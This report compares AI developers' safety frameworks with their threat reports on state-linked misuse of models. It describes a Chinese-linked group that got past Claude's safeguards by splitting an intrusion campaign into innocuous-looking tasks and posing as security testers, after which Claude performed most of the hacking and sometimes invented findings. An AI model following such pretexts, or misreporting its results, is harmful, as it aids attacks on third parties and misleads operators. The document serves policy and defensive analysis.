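# State actors in AI developers' safety frameworks and threat reports

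## Safety frameworks, threat reports and the apparent contradiction

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of document about misuse. A safety framework sets out which model capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what safeguards each requires. A threat report describes malicious users the developer found on its models and what it did about them. Both cover state actors, meaning government bodies and groups that work under their direction, but developers seem at first to treat these actors in opposite ways in the two kinds of document.

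Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14 of that year, committed the company to stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It described those safeguards as protection against misuse and theft by "non-state adversaries". Six months later, while that version was still in effect, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) announced that the company had caught and stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. A reader of both documents may fairly ask which attackers Anthropic thinks it faces.

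### What each document is for

In a safety framework, a developer makes promises about severe harm before it releases a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists four features of the risks that suit such a policy. The model adds to the danger beyond what a search engine already does. The harm would be very large, on the scale of mass casualties or tens of billions of dollars. There is a credible, even if unlikely, path to it. The damage could come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. Anthropic made a similar distinction in version 2.2 of its framework, which covered catastrophic risks and left misinformation and fraud to its Usage Policy, the general rules for its customers.

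The promise makes the use of a model conditional on a safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees, and again before public release. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, based on a written report, and then shared the decision with the board. Anthropic meant the policy to serve as an internal operating procedure, a public statement of its plans, a prototype for other companies, and possibly a guide for regulators.

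METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published its first version on September 19 of that year (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI followed within months with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. The practice began as voluntary, but the report also quotes a California law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

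Anthropic's promise has changed in strength since version 2.2. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry and cannot promise by itself. This version also refers to states more openly, recommending that AI that could automate the work of large research teams have safeguards strong enough to hold even against users backed by top-tier states. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after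 the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework too. But Anthropic's version 2.2 was in force when the company caught the Chinese group, so it is the right version to compare with the company's announcement.

Investigators write threat reports after they have found people misusing a model that is already on the market. Anthropic's reports come from its Threat Intelligence team, which is part of the company's Safeguards organisation. The company says it publishes the findings to help people in industry, government and research strengthen their own defences. OpenAI gives much the same reason in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a February 2026 notice in which it also says it has been publishing threat reports for two years. That puts the start in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. Anthropic's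 series includes reports from March, August and November 2025 and from September 2026.

Threat reports cover a much wider range of misuse than frameworks do. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Threat reports are also selective. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. A developer can see only what happens on its own models, and its reports cannot show how many state operations went unnoticed. A separate Anthropic analysis of cyber misuse gives a sense of the number of cases behind a threat report. It drew on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found partly through automated safeguards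 and partly through its investigators' work.

### Safeguards, thresholds and uplift

Someone who wants to do harm with a model can either use it through the developer's service or steal it. Deployment safeguards are measures against harmful use by people who have access. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, banning users, and running classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. For example, a classifier might cut off an answer partway through when a user asks how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around these measures.

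Security safeguards are measures against theft, chiefly of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't apply classifiers, monitor use or ban accounts. The model's trained refusals don't help much either, since Anthropic noted in version 2.2 that a little further training would probably remove them. Anthropic's list of security safeguards includes requiring other people's approval before an employee can access the weights, and planting fake weights on the network and watching for anyone who touches them. More recently, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

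The group that Anthropic stopped in 2025 was using Claude as a customer, through accounts that the company could close, and had not stolen the model's weights. A state that did steal them would not appear in a report about banned accounts.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model crosses the threshold behind the phrase "non-state adversaries", for example, when it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. At that point, version 2.2 required Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards for deployment and security. If testing could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown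 security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That ability meets the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework, which calls for stronger safeguards.

Developers set their thresholds largely by uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with the model than with the other means they have. A chemistry graduate who could not make a nerve agent from textbooks, but could with a model's guidance, gains a great deal. The same answers give next to nothing to a government laboratory that has known how to make the agent for decades. This is roughly why the frameworks are concerned with weaker attackers. The Frontier Model Forum says that, for weapons of mass destruction, developers pay particular attention to cases where AI would give less-resourced actors abilities that only a few well-resourced ones had before.

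Uplift is measured against a baseline, and developers do not all use the same one. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, compares the help a model gives novices in making biological and chemical weapons with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's example baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons is now a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A company could instead compare its model with those its rivals already sell, and the same answers might then not count as uplift. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline may hold back a careful developer while others press ahead, and that a moving one may let the accepted level of risk gradually rise.

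Threat reports use "uplift" for something that has already happened. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One group in that report had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. The agents sped up the work of a group that already knew how to write malware. Developers writing a framework have to forecast uplift from tests, while investigators try to estimate it from the traces of a real operation. Neither has a clean measurement of what the attacker would have managed without the model.

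Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. Anthropic gives each group it finds misusing its models a Generative Threat Group (GTG) number, and the malware-rebuilding group is GTG-20006. The company ties it to Russian state espionage because one operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets fitted, and the evidence agreed with public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. This evidence is not proof, and developers' wording varies with their confidence. In November 2025 Anthropic called the group behind the espionage campaign Chinese state-sponsored, but in September 2026 it described the same campaign as "suspected state-sponsored". "State-linked" is a safer general term for an operation that the reporting company judges to serve a government or have ties to one. Anthropic adds that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an operation from the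 skill involved, because lone operators can now run campaigns that once took a team.

Disruption is a developer's response to finding such an operation. The developer usually bans the accounts and shares what it has learned with the authorities, other companies and sometimes the victims. A safeguard claim is a developer's statement that its safeguards hold against certain attackers who seek a certain harm. Attackers the claim does not cover are out of scope, and the danger they pose is part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when all the safeguards are in place.

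### The charge of contradiction

Put as an argument, the charge against a company in Anthropic's position has three premises.

1. In its safety framework the company leaves states out: it does not claim that its safeguards would hold against them.
2. In its threat reports the company shows that state actors are present on its models and that it acts against them.
3. One company should assume one set of adversaries, whichever document it is writing.

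If all three are true, either Anthropic promised too little in its framework, since it can and does stop states, or its threat reports overstate the significance of catching an opponent that its own policy treats as one it cannot stop.

Whether the framework excludes states depends on its full wording. "Non-state adversaries" is only shorthand for a longer passage in version 2.2 on who is in scope. A developer might exclude every state or only the most capable ones, and might do so only for theft of the weights or for misuse as well. There are signs that Anthropic considers states in relation to misuse too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026 and completed that October, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. One reason the company gave was to stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors".

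Establishing whether states use the models requires checking which operations developers have described and how firmly they attribute each one. Outside coverage does not settle the matter. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that people with links to governments in Mali, China and Iran had used Claude for surveillance, but its source was Anthropic's own threat report. The premise also says that the company acts against states. Disruption begins only after someone has started to misuse the model, and the question is whether it amounts to the kind of protection that a framework promises.

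The argument depends mainly on the demand that the framework and the threat reports share a single set of adversaries. Critics are more likely to take this premise for granted than any other, because it sounds like a demand for consistency. It holds only if the framework and the reports are about the same attackers trying to do the same thing, so one has to compare the harm and the route of attack in each before concluding that they conflict.

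Even if the wording is consistent, Anthropic's reason for excluding certain state attackers could still be mistaken. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it excluded them because the model should add little to the harm they can already do. That is a factual claim about uplift, and the operations in the threat reports are some of the evidence for judging it. If state actors gain more than Anthropic supposed, the stated reason for the exclusion no longer holds, and the residual risk from states is larger than a reader of the framework would think.

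## What it means for a framework to exclude state actors

A developer can include state actors in its safety framework or exclude them in several ways, and what it admits by excluding them depends on how it does so.

- It can name states as out of scope. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed attackers whom its safeguards against theft did not have to stop, and some state programs were on the list.
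- It can set a capability threshold by what novices or small groups would gain. Under its current policy, Anthropic first considers whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons.
- It can say nothing about states. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cyber attacks by what a model can do to well-protected systems, without naming a user.
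- It can include states, as Anthropic now does in its recommendation on AI able to automate large research teams.

Only a developer that names states as out of scope tells readers that it is making no claim about them. A threshold based on novices determines when safeguards begin to apply, but those safeguards may still stop a government scientist who asks the same question as a student. If a framework doesn't mention states, readers have to guess whether it covers them. A framework that does include states may do anything from making a binding promise about them to mentioning them in one line of a threat assessment.

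### The attackers in version 2.2

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the attackers in the ASL-3 Security Standard in three slightly different ways. They are "non-state attackers" in the summary and "most attackers" at the start of the standard. The two lists that follow are the most exact description and the best guide to what Anthropic had to show.

Version 2.2 did cover some state attackers, despite the wording of the summary. The groups in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's employees, and state-sponsored programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". An example of the last would be a government group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies.

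Two categories of attacker are out of scope. The first is state-sponsored programs that "specifically target us", for instance by recruiting an insider or using a novel attack chain. An attack chain is the series of steps an intruder takes from a first foothold to its goal, and a novel one gives defenders no familiar pattern to look for. The second is roughly ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can build such chains out of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker).

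Anthropic therefore drew the line mostly by method and aim. The same intelligence service would be in scope while it searched the internet for any company with weak security, but out of scope once it targeted Anthropic specifically and built something new to attack it. The policy's table of thresholds uses the phrase "non-state adversaries", which is inaccurate because some state programs were in scope and some non-state groups were not.

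Some cases also fall between the lists. A state group that singles out Anthropic but tries only ordinary phishing is out of scope because of its aim, but arguably in scope because of its technique, since Anthropic explained "non-targeted" as meaning that the attacker uses no novel attack chain. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for resolving such ambiguities.

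Anthropic did not have to show that its traps and access controls would be enough against state actors that were out of scope. Those defences still remained in place, and a trap made of fake model weights can catch a spy as well as a criminal.

### The stated reason

Anthropic gave one reason for excluding these groups, which was that it expected further testing to confirm that the model, if stolen, "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". It did not write that determined states are impossible to stop, or that stopping them would cost too much. Cost may well have mattered, though, because the company expected even the ASL-3 standard to take up roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it said that safeguards should be in proportion to a model's risks.

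The "further testing" was a follow-up capability assessment, which Anthropic had to run while it upgraded a model to ASL-3. ASL-3 applied once a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon. The assessment checked that the model was still well short of the next thresholds, one of which concerned help to state weapons programs. The reasoning was that a state would gain little from stealing such a model, so Anthropic did not need to show that it could keep that state out. If Anthropic could not show that the model was well short of those thresholds, ASL-3 was no longer enough and the reason for the exclusion no longer held.

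This reasoning is fairly sound for weapons of mass destruction, whatever the tests then find. The next threshold is a slight mismatch because it concerned "moderately resourced" state programs, and a state able to build a new attack chain against Anthropic probably has more resources than that. But if a modest program gains little from the model, a rich one with decades of experience should usually gain less.

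The larger difficulty is that the tests covered a limited range of harms. Version 2.2 had thresholds for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and AI research, but not for cyber operations. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities to watch, and promised to consult experts, run tests and consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It left the threshold and the safeguards for a later version. A model could therefore pass the follow-up assessment because Anthropic was satisfied that it would not help a state build a bomb, even though the policy did not specify how much help to that state's hackers would be too much.

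### The deployment standard

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard does not list groups as in or out of scope. It required Anthropic to meet seven criteria, including layered defences, quick repair of jailbreaks and continued monitoring. The red-teaming criterion, under which testers attack the safeguards as a malicious user would, comes closest to describing an attacker. Testing had to show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe beyond what other available tools allowed.

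That criterion does not exclude states. The only limit is in the table of thresholds, where Anthropic described the purpose of both ASL-3 standards as protection from "non-state adversaries". The phrase could restrict the criteria, so that Anthropic never had to test against a state's resources, or it could be a loose summary, as it certainly was for the security standard. Version 2.2 does not make clear which reading is correct.

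A later document suggests that Anthropic had not been testing against attackers of that kind. When Anthropic set its jailbreak-finding goal, which it has since met, it wrote that it might later need to prevent misuse by actors more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate, such as state-sponsored teams. The goal applied only to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it is no evidence of whether Anthropic can stop state hackers from getting help with an intrusion.

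### Where states come back in

States reappear in version 2.2 at the thresholds above ASL-3. CBRN-4 was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs that already have expert teams, for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. For testing, Anthropic defined the threshold more concretely, as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

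The CBRN-4 threshold concerns a state program that might gain too much from using a model, while the other relevant threshold, AI R&D-5, concerns theft of the model, probably by a state. A model reaches AI R&D-5 by dramatically accelerating AI progress, which Anthropic put at about two years of the 2018–2024 trend within a single year. Anthropic would then have needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop even states from stealing the weights.

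Version 2.2 therefore postponed full protection against states until models were more capable. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 standards for both deployment and security, but it had not yet written either standard.

### From version 2.0 to the current policy

The list of excluded attackers dates from version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic added CBRN-4, a weapons threshold defined by what state programs would gain, in version 2.1 on March 31, 2025. For the five and a half months in between, the policy excluded targeted state attacks but had no such threshold.

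Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025, and changed only which insiders were excluded. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated" covered anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, regardless of their skill.

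The reason for this change differed from the reason for excluding states. Anthropic argued that the danger at the lower weapons threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, than from a theft. In its view, the few employees able to steal a model would not change the risk much, and the matching threshold for AI research mainly concerned sabotage by the AI system itself. The argument about the weapons threshold is reasonable if a stolen model stays with one thief, but weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because everyone could then get an unguarded copy.

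Anthropic removed the lists in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It explained that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for future models, and that it preferred to set out what a developer should be able to argue and which actors the argument should address. The new table has separate columns for Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, keeps this layout. Its two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, omit the radiological and nuclear weapons that the older CBRN thresholds covered.

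CB-1 covers non-novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level argue that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, either by using the model or by stealing it. It suggests precautions against theft by opportunists. This is a modest standard, since version 2.2 described ASL-2, the level below, as stopping most opportunistic attackers.

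CB-2 covers novel weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new agent when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. By "well-resourced" Anthropic means, for example, having millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs.

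Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since CBRN-4, and it no longer mentions states. In version 3.0, the actors were "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the damage had to far exceed that of COVID-19. The present wording dates from version 3.3, in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on the revision. Both a small state program and a rich terrorist group would fit the description of a well-resourced team.

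The written list of exclusions is gone, but much of its substance survives. At CB-1, the recommended argument concerns individuals and small teams, which leaves out states as the old list did. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it built to a standard that did not cover targeted state attacks. At CB-2, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ from its own plans. It recommends that the industry be able to withstand even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, with security that would stop many state operations. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. Under version 2.2, it had expected the corresponding threshold to require ASL-4. Anthropic therefore promises less against states at this threshold than it did in 2025, although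 the removal of the list could easily suggest the opposite.

Anthropic does explicitly mention states at the threshold for automated research, which covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the AI. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and in April 2026 the company reported that it had launched them. The research may produce the necessary protection, but the plan sets no deadline for having it in place.

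This part of the policy may already apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Meeting the threshold does not turn the recommendation about states into an unconditional promise, though Anthropic has made conditional ones. In version 3.0, for instance, it promised to delay development until it could argue that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it had a significant lead over its competitors.

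The current policy also adds a new ground for excluding attackers. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If governments joined one, the same reasoning might exclude some states because of their commitments, however capable they were.

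### RAND's security levels

Anthropic expresses its recommendation on theft as "RAND SL4". The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, an American research institute. The study defines five security levels by the kind of operation that each should be able to defeat, and it measures operations by people, time and money:

- SL1 is for amateurs, such as one person working for a few days with up to $1,000.
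- SL2 is for professional but opportunistic efforts, such as one capable hacker working for several weeks with up to $10,000.
- SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, with around ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million.
- SL4 is for the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, with around 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.
- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, with around 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

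Nationality does not affect the ranking. The institutions at SL4 and SL5 are in practice mostly the intelligence services of major powers, but a poorly equipped state might not get beyond SL3. Ranking institutions this way avoids the breadth of the word "state", which covers both a small country's police force and the best-funded signals agency in the world.

Anthropic's in-scope list in version 2.2, which includes organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, is fairly close to SL3. The amendment of May 2025 then removed the employees best placed to steal the weights, who are part of the threat at SL3. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that safeguards hold against users backed by top-tier states, but it suggests SL4 security, which should defeat a major intelligence service's ordinary operation but not one that the service makes a top priority. If a model really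 could automate AI research, its weights might well become such a priority.

### Other developers

OpenAI set out its current thresholds in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to novices. It can reach the Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The expert could work for a state, but neither definition mentions states. The security requirements describe kinds of control, such as access management and auditing, rather than groups of attackers. OpenAI therefore has no counterpart to Anthropic's old list, and its requirements do not show whether it expects to prevent a determined state from obtaining its model weights. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, and the new version might change this.

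Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses RAND's security levels. Its threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources, and it recommends security of around SL2 for models that reach it. That is well below the level needed against a capable state, so the framework excludes such states without naming them. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it.

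Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend security against major state operations when a model could automate AI research. A state with an old weapons program has little use for a model that teaches chemistry, but it could benefit greatly from stealing one that does the work of a research laboratory.

Meta says in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) that it considers both state and non-state actors. Of the companies compared here, it comes closest to including states as a general rule. But this statement alone commits Meta only to considering these actors when it works out how harm might occur, which is a weaker commitment than claiming that its safeguards would stop them.

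The table sets these texts side by side. "Both" in the third column means deployment and security safeguards.

| Developer and text | Date | Safeguard type | Harm | Position of state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, ASL-3 | May 2025 | Security | Theft of a model that could help novices make CBRN weapons or automate entry-level AI research | Untargeted state programs in scope; programs that specifically target Anthropic out of scope |
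| Anthropic, version 2.2, ASL-3 | May 2025 | Deployment | Catastrophic misuse for CBRN weapons | No group excluded in the criteria; purpose described as protection from "non-state adversaries" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, ASL-4 | May 2025 | Both | Uplift to state weapons programs; dramatic acceleration of AI progress | State-level theft in scope; standards not yet written |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, CB-1 | July 2026 | Both | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Not named; the recommended argument concerns individuals and small teams |
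| Anthropic, version 3.4, CB-2 | July 2026 | Both | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not named; SL4 recommended to the industry, at least ASL-3 planned by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, automated research | July 2026 | Both | Catastrophe made possible by very fast research | Users backed by top-tier states included, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Both | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks | Not named; weapons thresholds refer to novices and experts, cyber thresholds to no particular user |
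| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 2025 | Security | Weapons of mass destruction; automated AI research | Ranked by capacity; about SL2 for weapons, up to SL4 for AI research |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2026 | General statement on threats | Severe harms in general | State and non-state actors both considered |

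## Which state-linked operations developers say they disrupted

The charge of contradiction assumes that states use the models, and almost all the evidence that they do comes from the companies themselves. Between June 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described about thirty operations that they linked to a government, or at least to a country whose government would have welcomed the work. About half were linked to China. Because threat reports are selective, these numbers are a poor guide to which state uses AI most.

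### China

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November. It labeled the group responsible GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese state-sponsored. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic said the group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

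The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands as well as write software. The group's operators built a system that broke an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, so that each job looked like routine work. They also told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets, and Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. Claude also kept written records, which made it easy for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams.

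Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work on its own. People stepped in mainly to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what data to take. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work, which can greatly affect the result. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3–5% of the work in these examples, well under the 10–20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. But people made the most important decisions in those minutes, and these figures exclude the work of building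 the system.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can verify little of this account. Anthropic named no victims, did not explain why it thought the group was Chinese or worked for a state, and gave no level of confidence for that attribution in its full report. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that help other defenders look for the same group. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, and it may have had good reasons not to publish more. The claim that the intrusions happened is probably the most reliable part of the account, because the victims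 Anthropic notified could contradict it. The 80–90% estimate is the least reliable, because only Anthropic has the full logs.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that used the same infrastructure as Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, the security industry's names for two hacking groups that others had already publicly attributed to China. The users asked ChatGPT for public information on US Special Operations Command, satellite communications and military networks. They also asked for help with scripts for guessing passwords and scanning servers, though much of the work was ordinary system administration. OpenAI shared technical traces with other companies. It did not describe any break-in that the model had helped carry out.

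Most of OpenAI's Chinese cases are influence operations. The most detailed concerns a campaign against critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the full report behind its February notice, describes a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a progress report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports by the user described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than a hundred tactics for wearing down dissidents.

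OpenAI checked some of the user's claims, which could have been exaggerated. It found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms from late October. A website the user described, which published dissidents' personal details, had the same name as a site OpenAI had tied to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. The user's account of a fake obituary for a living dissident matched press reports from 2023. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had only a few views each, and the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of its accounts within days.

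OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that "likely originated in China". The first group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Its operators used the vocabulary of China's public security system in their prompts, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

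OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it depends on data centres and was itself a target, but it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting worries that many Americans sincerely hold. It placed the activity in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads.

OpenAI's June 2025 report describes two other Chinese influence operations. "Sneer Review" produced comments about a Taiwanese game, a Pakistani activist and the closure of the US Agency for International Development, while "Uncle Spam" argued both sides of American disputes such as the one over tariffs. OpenAI has also found two likely Chinese operations that seemed to be looking for informants. The operators of "VAGue Focus", reported in June 2025, posed as journalists and consultants, and translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy.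 The users behind "Silver Lining Playbook", reported in February 2026, drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI could not tell whether either operation obtained any information.

Anthropic's Chinese cases from 2026 look more like the everyday work of a security service. In September, the company described four surveillance operations. In the first, a user who didn't know Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters there, and to translate their replies as they arrived. In the second, a user compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians. In the third, accounts that Anthropic linked to local police and state security bodies monitored dissidents in China and abroad. The fourth operation turned foreign news into daily briefings for officials and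 scored each item for political sensitivity.

Three further Chinese cases concern military work. One user built software for planning attacks on air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked that user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. A second user drafted a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, probably for the Chinese navy, though Anthropic said it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation. A third gathered public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases.

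### Russia

GTG-20006 is the best-supported espionage case that either company has published. Anthropic connects this group to Midnight Blizzard, and in September 2026 it called the group's methods and targets "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The true number is probably higher, because the group also scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

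Anthropic says the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. The group then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned about the suppliers and an unannounced product. Anthropic says it also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records. To reach people while they were travelling, the group compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and sent guests' traffic to its own servers. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, and its targets there included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

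The group used Claude to rebuild its malware, research targets, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic places the group in the middle of its range for autonomy. A person made each targeting decision, but some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, as in all the cyber cases in its report, and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

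Unlike GTG-1002, this campaign has some outside corroboration. Microsoft published a report on the hotel operation, which it called CaptiveCrunch, in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that Microsoft had linked the activity to Storm-2945, a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

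Microsoft's report makes it much more likely that the hotel operation happened and that Russian spies ran it. It gives weaker support to the rest of Anthropic's account, such as the drone thefts and how much work Claude did. The two attributions are also not fully independent, because Anthropic relied partly on public reporting to identify the group.

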